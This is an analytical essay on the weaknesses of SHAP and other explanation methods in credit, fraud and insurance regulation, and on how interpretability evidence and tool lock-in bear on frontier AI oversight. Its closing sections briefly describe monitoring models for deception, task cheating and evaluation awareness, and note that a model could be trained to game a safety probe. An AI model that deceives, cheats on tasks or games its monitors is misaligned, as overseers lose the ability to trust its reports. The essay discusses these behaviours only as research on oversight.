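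*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. In this line of work, a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. For example, a lender might approve everyone with a guarantor, and approve the rest only if they have no existing loan. For an applicant with both a guarantor and a loan, the guarantor alone ensures approval, so the loan is irrelevant. If half of all applicants have a guarantor and half, independently, have a loan, the loan still gets a SHAP value of −1/8. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives similar examples for models with continuous inputs and outputs.

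People can disagree about whether this is a fault. Without a guarantor, the loan would have hurt the applicant's chances, and some readers would want to know that. But a reader would be wrong to assume that every bar on the chart represents a reason for the approval.

### Correlated inputs and the tests of 2026

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different theorem. When two features carry almost the same information, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are two such features, and a lender trains its model twice with different random seeds. One model relies on income, and an equally good one relies on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete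 ranking cannot call the two features tied. The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

A refusal letter has to describe the model that made the decision. If that model relied on income, income is the accurate reason, even if a retrained model would have relied on something else. The objection that the cited reason is arbitrary is therefore true only of the training process. The theorem is a stronger objection to broader claims based on the feature ranking. A validator who reads the ranking as a finding about borrowers may be seeing an effect of the random seed, and so may an auditor who checks the ranking for a proxy for race or sex.

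A month later, Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank of England's Model Review and Development Division, measured the problem in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a staff blog that carries its authors' views and not the Bank's. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. They fitted four kinds of model to each dataset, applied SHAP and three other methods, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true weights. They repeated this 500 times.

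When features were independent, rank agreement for the top ten was close to 1, a perfect match. When features were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and the model, and it was negative in some runs. Top-three features often dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

These scores are poor, but they measure how well SHAP recovers the coefficients that generated the data, not how faithfully it describes the fitted model. A model may learn those coefficients imperfectly. If it puts its weight on the wrong one of two correlated features, a faithful SHAP chart will show that and score lower as a result. Cickovic and Serafino nevertheless describe the results as a failure to identify what drives a model's behaviour. For linear regression, the model's errors can be separated from SHAP's by comparing the fitted coefficients with both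 the true ones and the SHAP ranking, but they do not report that comparison. Their simulation is good evidence against using SHAP to learn what causes defaults, but much weaker evidence that SHAP misreports the factors a model scored.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established measures for scoring explanations against the fitted model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose a model approves anyone with either a guarantor or a large deposit, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the guarantor scores perfectly on the first measure but fails the second, because the deposit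 alone is enough for approval.

Shanklin and colleagues still see hope for measurement. They regard faithfulness as one requirement that leaves some choices open, and they think the purpose of the explanation can justify some of those choices. A lender would have to argue for a particular measure before a good score on it could count as evidence that the lender's letters are accurate.

### What can be said for SHAP

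The best defence of SHAP is that it correctly computes what it is meant to compute. SHAP's developers call the tree version "fast and exact" in the current documentation, under several possible assumptions about how features depend on each other. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) supplied the first complete proof for the version that uses independent replacement. Caraker and colleagues say their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, which "correctly computes Shapley values for each model".

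The defence answers the charge that the arithmetic is wrong, but most of the critics objected to the assumptions about dependence between features, or to what people infer from the result. In some settings neither does much harm. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model is linear and its features are independent, each SHAP value is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average for that feature, which is about what anyone would expect. This fits with the near-perfect scores on independent data in the Bank staff's simulation.

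Each fix for correlated features has a drawback. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features, so that a chart has one bar for credit behaviour instead of eight and duplicates no longer split the attribution. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that a lender can't get the group's value by adding up the bars it already has. Suppose a model awards 60 points only to applicants who pass three checks, two on income and one on repayment history, and the reference applicant fails all three. Each check gets 20 points, so the two income checks add up to 40. If they are grouped before the calculation, the 60 points are split equally between income and repayment history, and income gets 30. Somebody therefore has to decide what the groups are, and the lender has to recompute all the values using them.

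The conditional version of SHAP never sends impossible applicants to the model, but it requires an estimate of how every set of features depends on every other, and it again gives credit to inputs the model doesn't read. A causal version needs a diagram of what causes what, which few lenders have. Cickovic and Serafino consider both impractical for routine use. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values. This cuts the rate of reversed rankings to below 1% and ranks interchangeable features as tied. The remedy is awkward for a refusal letter, since only one of those models would have scored the applicant.

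### Two lags

The dates for SHAP are clear enough to compare the two kinds of validation lag, which are the time from use to testing and the time from testing to changed practice.

| Date | Event | Time since SHAP's release | Time since the first critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Lundberg and Lee publish SHAP | | |
| 2018 | The fast version for trees appears | About 1 year | |
| August 2019 | Sundararajan and Najmi publish their counterexamples | About 2 years | |
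| November 2019 | Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's tree software has changed | About 2 years | 3 months |
| November 2024 | The Bank of England reports SHAP in use at 64% of surveyed firms with AI | About 7 years | 5 years |
| June 2026 | Cickovic and Serafino write that users often overlook the known warnings | About 9 years | Nearly 7 years |
| November 2026 | Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposal based on Baseline Shapley | About 9 years | 7 years |

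The second lag was much longer than the first. Serious testing began about two years after publication, and even sooner after adoption if regulated firms took a while to start using the method. Trials with people also began early, so the first lag was short even for someone who doesn't count counterexamples as tests of SHAP in use. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct.

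The software changed quickly. In a footnote to the 25 November 2019 version of their paper, Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's developers had already changed the tree explainer in line with the paper's argument. By 2022 the software used independent replacement whenever the user supplied a reference dataset. Because the fix was a default setting, a firm could have benefited from it without reading the criticism or noticing that its numbers now meant something different.

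Practice in firms is harder to date. The 64% figure shows only that firms still used SHAP five years after the first critique, and they may have been using it more carefully than before. Cickovic and Serafino suggest otherwise, because they say modern workflows rarely group correlated features, but this is the impression of two specialists, not a survey. The evidence supports a lag of at least five years for many firms, and probably closer to seven.

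Some of that delay was reasonable, because the critics agreed that SHAP was easy to misread but disagreed about what to do instead. Janzing and colleagues recommended independent replacement, and within months Kumar and colleagues explained what was wrong with it. A bank's validator could not have found one agreed instruction in the two papers, but could have used them as early as 2020 to list claims that a SHAP chart does not support.

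The US bank's proposal is the clearest sign of a changed procedure. It ranks possible sets of reasons by their average Baseline Shapley contribution to choose which reasons to give in a refusal letter. Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules and purposes of refusal letters justify some of the choices in this procedure and leave others open. Sundararajan and Najmi had recommended Baseline Shapley seven years earlier.

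## Checkbox explanation: how evidence comes to be counted and not checked

Published criticism of a method changes what a firm does only if somebody there has to act on it. A rule that requires an explanation but sets no standard of accuracy doesn't require anyone to act on the criticism, so the firm can file a SHAP chart in 2026 as it could in 2018.

### An approval that no chart could fail

Suppose a supervisor requires lenders to explain the outputs of their credit models but doesn't specify how closely an explanation has to match the model. A developer runs SHAP and pastes the chart into the validation template. A reviewer sees a chart with sensible-looking features and a paragraph on limitations, and marks the item complete. The reviewer would probably have done the same if the chart had come from a different model with the same inputs.

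The problem in this example is that no result would count as failing the item. Nobody is being dishonest or even especially careless. When the same reviewer checks the model's predictions, the file has to show how well the model separated past borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid, and the reviewer can send back a model that did no better than chance. There is no equivalent record of correct explanations to compare the chart with, so the reviewer would first have to choose a test.

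Official guidance often gives the reviewer little help. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from authorities in five countries and found that only a couple mention explainability explicitly. In the others, it is implicit in provisions such as those on governance, documentation and validation. A reviewer using those guidelines has to infer that the bank needs an explanation at all, and has even less guidance on deciding whether the explanation is accurate.

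It is also hard to say whether an explanation has failed without knowing who it is for. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out that developers use explanations of credit scores for debugging, while consumers need something they can contest or act on. A chart that is good enough for debugging may be useless to a customer who was refused credit. If the rule doesn't state the explanation's purpose, the lender can always name one that the chart serves.

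American credit law is a partial exception because it requires a lender's stated reasons to be accurate, and they can fail that requirement. But even before the CFPB withdrew its circular, it set no numerical standard for accuracy, such as a maximum share of letters that may name a wrong factor. A lender could therefore break the rule without any reviewer seeing a failed test.

The EU's AI Act requires that users can interpret the outputs of high-risk systems appropriately and that human oversight guards against undue reliance on them, but it offers little technical guidance on how to achieve either. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI about these duties. Several expected companies to respond with weak explanations. One predicted "superficial explanations just to meet regulations", and another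 "easy but ineffective solutions". These forecasts come from the eight people who agreed to take part out of 50 approached. They suggest that insiders see a temptation to offer weak explanations, but they don't show how many firms have done so.

There is little direct evidence on how often people check their explanations. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explainability method, most often feature attribution. Eight either had not evaluated whether the explanation was faithful to the model or had assumed that it was. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only three named regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey is limited evidence about compliance departments. But people who explain a model for their own purposes should, if anything, care more about whether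 the explanation is right, and many of these respondents still did not know how to check.

A firm can also set out to satisfy the reviewer. Huang and Hooker, who work on actuarial studies and statistics, describe how a firm could do this with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one input changes. To find the value for age 19, the software sets every customer's age to 19 and averages the predictions, even for customers with thirty years of driving experience. They altered an insurance model's behaviour for these impossible customers until the plot looked neutral on age, while predictions for real policyholders hardly changed. Huang and Hooker call this "interpretability arbitrage".

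In that case the reviewer does have a criterion, since a plot that rose steeply with age might fail. But the criterion covers only how the plot looks, so the insurer can meet it by altering the plot. Their demonstration concerns a different tool from SHAP, and they do not report a real case of an insurer doing this. The demonstration does mean that adding a pass mark won't help if it measures the wrong thing.

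### More confidence, no better decisions

A defender of loosely worded rules might say that no pass mark is necessary because a person reads the explanation. In this view, an experienced fraud analyst will notice and investigate if a chart looks odd or makes the model's reasoning look odd.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested something close to this in April 2026. They asked 37 people to review cases one at a time and decide whether each was a risk. The 3,735 reviews covered card fraud, two sets of credit records, income data and maternal health. Some cases came with no explanation, and others came with one of eight variants of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces an absent feature. The explanation showed bars for the four features with the largest Shapley values, plus short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", which the researchers added to imitate compliance practice.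 After each decision, participants rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

No variant reliably improved accuracy. The study reports odds ratios, which for accuracy compare the odds of a correct decision with an explanation to the odds without one, so 1 means no difference. The eight accuracy ratios ran from 0.76 to 1.19, and chance could account for all of them. However, three variants raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, with ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. If someone would have felt strongly confident about 40% of cases without an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 raises that to about 51%. The accuracy ratios for the same three variants were 1.05, 1.02 and 0.99.

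Two of those three variants were also the ones the software computed least accurately. To save time, the researchers used a neural network to estimate the Shapley values, and they compared its estimates with a slower calculation. For these two variants, the network found on average only 72% and 63% of the three most important features, compared with at least 82% for the other six. Participants couldn't see how accurate the estimates were. The network estimated the third variant that raised confidence well, so inaccuracy can't fully explain the effect, but participants' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether the chart was right.

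The further the model's score was from the truth, the less often people decided correctly, as one would expect if they mostly followed the score. An explanation that worked as a check would help most when the score was far off. The published analysis doesn't separate out those cases, so some explanations could have helped there and hurt elsewhere.

The researchers also found no positive association between the usual automated measures of explanation quality, such as faithfulness and sparsity, and how clear people found an explanation or how confident it made them. Setting a threshold on one of these measures would be an improvement, because it would give reviewers a test that a chart could fail, but the regulator still would not know whether the charts that passed were useful to their readers.

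The study is limited as evidence for fraud departments because only five of its 37 participants were professional fraud analysts and its estimates are imprecise. Explanations may help a little. For the variant with the best accuracy ratio, the results are compatible with a rise from 80% correct decisions to about 87%, but also with a fall. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. They measured participants' confidence, which might lead to this bias, but not how confidence affects behavior, such as whether a more confident analyst asks fewer colleagues for a second opinion.

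Kaur, Nori and colleagues had seen similar behaviour six years earlier among people who build models. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), they watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a dataset and a model that the researchers had tampered with. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which is simple enough to plot directly. In one case, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, so predicted income jumped at that age. A participant using the additive model saw the jump on the chart and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

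Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts altered so that the features that mattered least to the model appeared most important, and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content did affect them. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the tool, and their ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment did not differ significantly from the other group's. If reviewers keep such doubts to themselves, the doubts have no effect on whether a review ends in approval or refusal.

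Few participants in either group understood the charts, and only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction. But everyone in both studies had a tool, so the results don't show that charts made people worse at finding faults than they would have been without one. Participants with more machine-learning experience gave lower deployment ratings, which is somewhat reassuring for firms whose validators are specialists.

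### Internal evidence from the wrong case

In the experiment closest to the kind of evidence that frontier developers produce, Yoo gave internal measurements from a different case to a language model acting as auditor. This directly tests whether the content of the evidence matters to the auditor or only its presence.

The auditor wrote 600 reports, one on each of 60 policy passages under ten conditions, with instructions to cite evidence only when it directly supported a finding. It cited 93.2% of the available SAE entries when the evidence came from the right passage, and 95.9% in the control condition, where all the internal evidence came from the wrong passage. It cited a much smaller share of the other internal measurements. With the right evidence, it cited about a third of the entries listing words that the model's intermediate layers pointed towards, and about 3% of those recording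 what happened when researchers pushed the activations in a chosen direction. SAE entries have readable labels, and the ones the auditor kept reusing were broad terms, such as transparency and accountability, that suit almost any policy text.

Yoo's software also checked automatically that each cited entry existed in the package the auditor had received. A report built on the wrong package can pass this check on every citation. Yoo is clear that the check does not establish relevance, but a busy institution might use a similar one and record that the evidence had been verified.

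Five reviewers then scored the reports from four of the conditions against briefs written from the passages alone. The scores run from 1 to 5, and a high score for misuse is bad.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
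| Both of these | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from a different passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Even with the right internal evidence, the auditor wrote less useful reports than it did with plain extracts, unless it had both. With the wrong evidence, its reports were less correct than the extract-based ones in 54 of the 60 cases. In one case, the auditor was reading an exception in the EU AI Act that keeps some systems out of the high-risk category. It cited unrelated evidence about deployment and missed part of the rule that systems profiling people never qualify for the exception.

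Still, 39 of the 60 control reports scored 4 for correctness. All 60 got the maximum score for misuse, and every report based on extracts got the minimum, so at those extremes the misuse score reflects little more than which package the auditor had. Only the correctness score separates the 39 from the other control reports, and it needs some caution because the reviewers did not agree closely on it. In the 20 cases used to compare them, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.25, where 1 is perfect, though 91% of their scores were within a point of each other.

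Both models were small. The internal evidence came from Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, and the auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, which has about seven billion. A current frontier model or a careful person might notice that the evidence didn't match the passage.

This experiment differs from frontier oversight most in what is being audited. Yoo's auditor was interpreting a policy text that it had in front of it, and the internal evidence was an extra. Someone who wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective has no such text to fall back on, and the internal evidence may be the main reason for their conclusion. So the reassuring finding that most control reports were roughly right anyway would not carry over to frontier oversight, though the tendency to cite whatever readable evidence is supplied might.

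### Is it theatre?

*Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu, describes the status quo in financial AI as "regulatory compliance theater". It examines six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the UK and the US, and argues that current methods cannot meet the requirements for financial systems built on language models. Exact SHAP values cannot feasibly be computed, because the number of groups to evaluate doubles with every token (a word or part of a word) in the input. LIME's rankings can change when a user reruns it on the same input. A language model's written reasoning is no substitute. In experiments where a feature of the input biased the model's answers, only one of 426 biased outputs mentioned that feature.

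The result on written reasoning is strong evidence that a plausible explanation can omit what drove the answer. The argument about SHAP is weaker, because an estimate may be good enough even when an exact calculation is impossible. The argument also doesn't apply to lenders that use tree-based models.

Calling explanations "theatre" also accuses firms of producing them for an audience that will accept them whatever they contain. A method's technical faults can't establish that by themselves. The scrambled charts in the survey by Kaur and colleagues and the mismatched packages in Yoo's experiment are better evidence, because in both cases the researchers changed the content and observed whether readers objected. Neither study took place inside a regulated firm. The charge also seems overstated for American refusal letters, since the law requires them to be accurate.

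A required explanation may still be worth having when nobody can certify it, because it leaves a record and gives people something to question. Some evidence supports this. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for deployment, some because a chart had made them suspicious. One saw marital status at the top of the ranking and asked whether lenders should approve married people and not single ones. Participants who used the tools to investigate like this tended to argue against deployment. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about three-quarters of respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, though people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. That result fits poorly with their claim that explanations rarely influence real work.

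Yoo's experiment supports the reply in a different way. The misuse was visible because the auditor had to list its findings, the passages behind them and the internal evidence it cited as separate items. The irrelevant citations would have been much harder to spot in a few pages of smooth prose. The auditor's own warnings were too rare to help much.

The reply is a good reason to keep requiring explanations, but a much weaker reason to count them as evidence that a model is sound. The benefit comes entirely from the questions people ask, and the rule does not require anyone to ask them. The fraud-review study also raises the concern that an explanation may discourage the questions it was supposed to prompt if it makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

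None of these researchers measured how often a required explanation changes a decision at a bank or an insurer, though that figure would do the most to settle the dispute. A supervisor could ask a firm how many models it had rejected, changed or restricted because of what an explanation showed. If the firm reports none after several years, its models may have been unusually good, but more likely nobody was checking the explanations.

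## Tool lock-in: why a method outlasts its critics

A lender whose reviewers never reject a SHAP chart has little reason to replace the software that draws it. Switching would cost money, and a better chart would gain the lender nothing in a review that the old one already passes. Tool lock-in is even more likely when staff know SHAP, forms have a space for its chart, and the lender has a record of past approvals.

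Long use of SHAP doesn't prove lock-in, because a firm may keep it for debugging, where it works well enough, or because the critics of 2019 and 2020 never agreed on a replacement. Lock-in is the better explanation only if the firm would choose a different method if it were starting over, and nobody can observe that choice directly.

### What keeps SHAP in place

The best-supported reason firms use SHAP is that the software is free and suits the models they already have. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) describes TreeSHAP, the fast version for decision trees, as "close to a default choice" for explaining fraud models built with XGBoost. This fits the British survey, in which gradient-boosted trees were the most common type of model and most firms with AI used SHAP. However, a data scientist can delete SHAP from a script in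 minutes, so the software explains why firms adopted it but not why they would find it hard to stop.

The reasons firms would find it hard to stop using SHAP are mostly inferences from how regulated firms work. A lender that buys its credit model may receive SHAP charts as part of the product. It then can't change the method without persuading the supplier or switching to a new one. The Bank of England attributed firms' partial understanding of AI largely to models bought from suppliers, which makes this dependence on suppliers plausible but doesn't show who chose the explanation method.

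Staff training is a weaker cause of lock-in than it sounds, since few of the data scientists surveyed by Kaur and colleagues understood their charts. Staff who switched methods would lose familiarity more than expertise. Familiarity may still matter, because a reviewer is more likely to question a new kind of chart. Validation templates would add to the lock-in. If a bank's form has a space for a SHAP chart, anyone who prefers another method must first get the form changed, perhaps by a committee that sees no problem with the old one.

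Comparability across firms is a more respectable reason to keep using SHAP. A supervisor who reviews twenty lenders would rather read twenty charts of the same kind. But SHAP charts can come from different calculations. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) applied two SHAP estimators to the same neural network. The correlation between the resulting feature rankings was only 0.49, where 1 means an identical order. Some of the apparent comparability therefore comes only from the charts' shared layout.

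Acceptance by supervisors is probably the strongest pressure to use SHAP, though this too is an inference. If a common method turns out to mislead, a lender that used it has made the same mistake as its competitors, so a compliance officer could choose SHAP even while believing another method is more accurate. A compliance officer at an insurer could also cite the international insurance supervisors' 2025 paper, but nobody has shown that an insurer chose SHAP because of it.

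### The case for SHAP in 2026

Researchers were still recommending SHAP for compliance in 2026. *SHARC* (Vadrevu, 2026) applies it to stressed value-at-risk, an estimate of what a portfolio could lose in a crisis. The estimate affects how much capital a bank must hold, but it relies on Gaussian process regression, a flexible statistical method that is hard to explain to a supervisor. Vadrevu argues that SHAP solves this problem because its axioms correspond to what regulatory audits require.

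| SHAP property | Vadrevu's reading for auditors | What the property guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy and efficiency | SHAP explains every part of the capital figure | The contributions add up to the right total |
| Missingness | An input with a value of zero contributes nothing | An absent input gets zero, but an input whose value is zero may not |
| Consistency | A larger shock cannot contribute less | If the model changes so that an input contributes more, the input's SHAP value does not fall |

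Two of these readings are wrong. In a linear credit model with independent features, for example, an applicant with zero income is far below average, so income gets a large negative SHAP value, not zero. Consistency also doesn't require a larger input to contribute more. In the one-feature model from Kumar and colleagues, with the score 2 − (x − 1)², the SHAP value is +2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = 3, and no axiom is broken.

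SHAP has the property in the first row, and an auditor might well value it. But both answers in Janzing and colleagues' two-input example add up to the right total, so an auditor who checks the sum can't tell which one gives credit to an input the model ignores. To establish validity, Vadrevu would have to go beyond the axioms and show that one particular division of credit supports the claim a bank wants to make about its capital.

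SHAP also explains the wrong part of this system. The regression models predict an average return and a volatility for each of seven stock indices. SHAP takes those 14 predictions as inputs and assigns each a share of the capital figure calculated from them. It doesn't explain how the regression models made the predictions, even though those models were supposed to be the black box.

Vadrevu's main test is whether the indices that fall most in a scenario get the largest SHAP contributions. In a scenario of war in West Asia, Hong Kong's Hang Seng index falls by 45% and the Euro Stoxx 50 by 40%, yet the Euro Stoxx makes the largest contribution. The portfolio's make-up might explain this, but Vadrevu counts the test as passed in all three scenarios. A chart that only listed the shocks would have done better on this test. Vadrevu still recommends the SHAP chart as an exhibit for banks' capital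 filings, and a validation template might start this way.

Uddin and Aziz are more careful, because they test SHAP before recommending it. They drew 30 samples of the data and measured how well the feature rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.99 for XGBoost with TreeSHAP, which they consider well suited to regulatory documentation, but only 0.50 for a neural network that reads transactions in sequence. They sensibly conclude that firms need to assess SHAP's reliability separately for each type of model.

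But a stable ranking can still be wrong. A third model, which links transactions that share a card or merchant, scored a perfect 1.00 for stability, although Uddin and Aziz found its explanations less faithful than XGBoost's. They had applied SHAP only to that model's final layers, so this explanation also leaves out much of the computation. They cite a review which found that more than 80% of papers on explainable fraud detection use the model's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations, which is fairly direct evidence of a research habit.

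Gul and Homayounvala deal with SHAP's problems by adjusting the procedure around it. They acknowledge that correlated features can distort Shapley values, so they remove features with correlations above 0.90. That threshold does not remove the much milder correlations that disrupted SHAP's rankings in Cickovic and Serafino's simulation.

Their main concern is privacy. SHAP values can reveal whether a particular transaction was in the training data, and an attacker who saw them guessed correctly 61.67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They had deliberately made the model prone to memorising its data, so an ordinary model might leak less. They propose capping the size of the SHAP values and adding random noise before sharing them, which means an auditor would receive deliberately inaccurate explanations. All four systems they compare use TreeSHAP, so they don't test whether another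 kind of explanation would leak less.

These papers are evidence about compliance research, not about what banks file. But they show that a researcher can know about serious problems with SHAP and still treat it as the starting point. The regulatory argument can also persist after the regulation has been replaced. In July 2026, Vadrevu still presented the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models as current, three months after the agencies had replaced it.

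### Methods change quickly at the labs

Frontier interpretability looks very different. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then gave them lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say the team made significant tactical errors. It had judged SAEs by how closely they reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team didn't know how much error was acceptable or how a better score related to an SAE's usefulness. Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a practical task and measuring progress on that.

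For a while, the team was in much the same position as a lender using SHAP, with a convenient number but little idea what conclusions it supported. The team got out of that position in a little over a year. The people who had chosen the method were also the people whose work suffered when it worked poorly, which is rarely true in a compliance department.

Anthropic's team has also changed its main aim, which used to be a full account of a model's mechanisms, built from understandable components. Lindsey now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's tools also change quickly. In 2026 the company introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) had improved it into the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards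 the clusters that give poor readings. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

Researchers still use older methods alongside new ones. *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) described SAEs in June as "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variety. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) continued the older project of reading a network like a computer program, in a single-layer model. This doesn't look like lock-in, because the same teams are free to use other methods and often do.

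Overseers may not change as quickly as the labs, though. SHAP's developers responded to the first critique within months, while many firms took years, if they responded at all. In this comparison, the labs correspond to SHAP's developers, and government testers, outside auditors and review boards correspond to the banks. These overseers have not used interpretability evidence long enough to show how they behave when a method falls out of favour. One small hint is that Yoo's 2026 experiment put SAE labels from a Google model into evidence packages for policy audits after Google DeepMind's own team had moved on from SAEs.

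Shared tools could widen this divide. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the J++ lens with its code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models. Outsiders can learn on such tools, but they generally can't run them on the private models that overseers most need to assess. An auditor might therefore become expert in a public tool that the lab has already replaced internally.

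The J++ lens is also a "drop-in replacement" for the earlier one, so it works in existing software without changes. Users can easily abandon the worse version, but two reports could also show the same kind of readout from different lenses, much as SHAP charts kept their name when the default calculation changed.

### Do later rules inherit earlier evidence?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that legal rules can keep weak evidence in use. They describe an "incentive gradient" of three pressures that favour behavioural tests over close examination of a model's internals: developers want to deploy quickly, governments want their own industries to compete, and everyone finds simple tests easier to run. Once a rule accepts such tests as evidence for a safety claim, the drafters of the next rule are likely to accept them too.

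They offer this as a reasonable prior expectation, not a demonstrated cause, and that caution is justified. Their inventory covers 17 laws and other governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions, plus four more for comparison, and they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text. The inventory can show that many rules accept similar evidence, but not that the drafters of one rule took the standard from another, because the same three pressures acting on each government separately would produce the same pattern.

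California fits poorly with the argument that lawmakers inherit earlier standards. SB-1047 would have required third-party safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it, and its weaker successor, SB-53, relies on disclosure by developers. Political pressure explains this change better than precedent does. American financial rules don't simply accumulate either, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circular on credit algorithms in 2025.

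In one clear case involving SHAP, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues copied the insurance supervisors' flawed sample explanation for customers. Neither document is binding, but this case shows how an official example can spread without anyone checking it again.

In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) had made a related argument about explainability rules. They expected regulators without technical knowledge to drift towards what is "known, tried and true", and so to perpetuate bad practices because they are easy and widely accepted. The argument also lacks data, and all three had a commercial interest because they worked for a company whose own technique they presented as the better alternative. The mechanism is still plausible, because an official who has to name a method will find it easiest to name one that people already use.

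Seth and Sankarapu's argument is about behavioural testing as a proxy, so it doesn't show that rules have locked in any interpretability method. But their remedy could lock one in. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a safety claim with a probe, an experiment on the model's activations, and a comparison of the model before and after training. The probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time. They based this minimum on results from a study of deception probes, but their example of a claim to certify is that a model refuses to help make bioweapons.

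They anticipate some of the danger and propose that an independent body set the floors, so that developers can't negotiate them down, and that verifiers publish failures as well as successes. They also warn that a developer could train a model to do well on the probe without making it any safer. But they hope that by 2028 a filing under the EU AI Act could include a certificate reporting the probe's score. If regulators came to expect that certificate, 0.95 could remain the pass mark long after researchers had found a better test.

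### Where lock-in would most likely begin

Research habit is the least likely source of lasting lock-in. Habits do form, as DeepMind's year with SAEs shows, but the labs have the skills to notice when a method disappoints and good reasons to drop it.

Lock-in is harder to judge for commercial tools. OpenAI has held talks with the interpretability startup Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. An acquisition might take Goodfire's tools off the market, while a partnership could leave them available to other developers and auditors. A frontier lab with its own researchers can replace a supplier more easily than a small bank can. Auditors and agencies that buy a tool because they can't build one would be the customers most exposed to lock-in.

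Lock-in would most likely start with legal text, including technical standards and voluntary protocols that a later law might cite. Such a text can take years to revise, and the officials who enforce it may not know that researchers have lost confidence in a method it names. A developer whose model passes has no reason to tell them. SHAP instead became customary before the international bodies named it, but methods at the frontier labs may change too quickly to become customary in the same way. An early sign of lock-in would be a lab that still runs a probe or an SAE for its regulatory filings after its own researchers have stopped relying on it.

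## Where interpretability enters frontier oversight and how the setting differs

The methods used in Anthropic's published safety evidence have so far changed about as quickly as those its researchers use. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section of white-box analysis, which examines the model's internals as well as its outputs. One of the tools was an SAE. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, Anthropic trained the SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A companion page, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that used SAE features to monitor samples of training transcripts for deception, cheating on tasks and signs that the model had detected that it was being evaluated.

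By September, the white-box analysis for Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on a different tool. Such quick replacement avoids lock-in, but whatever researchers had learned about the error rates of SAEs did not carry over to the new tool.

### What developers use internal evidence for

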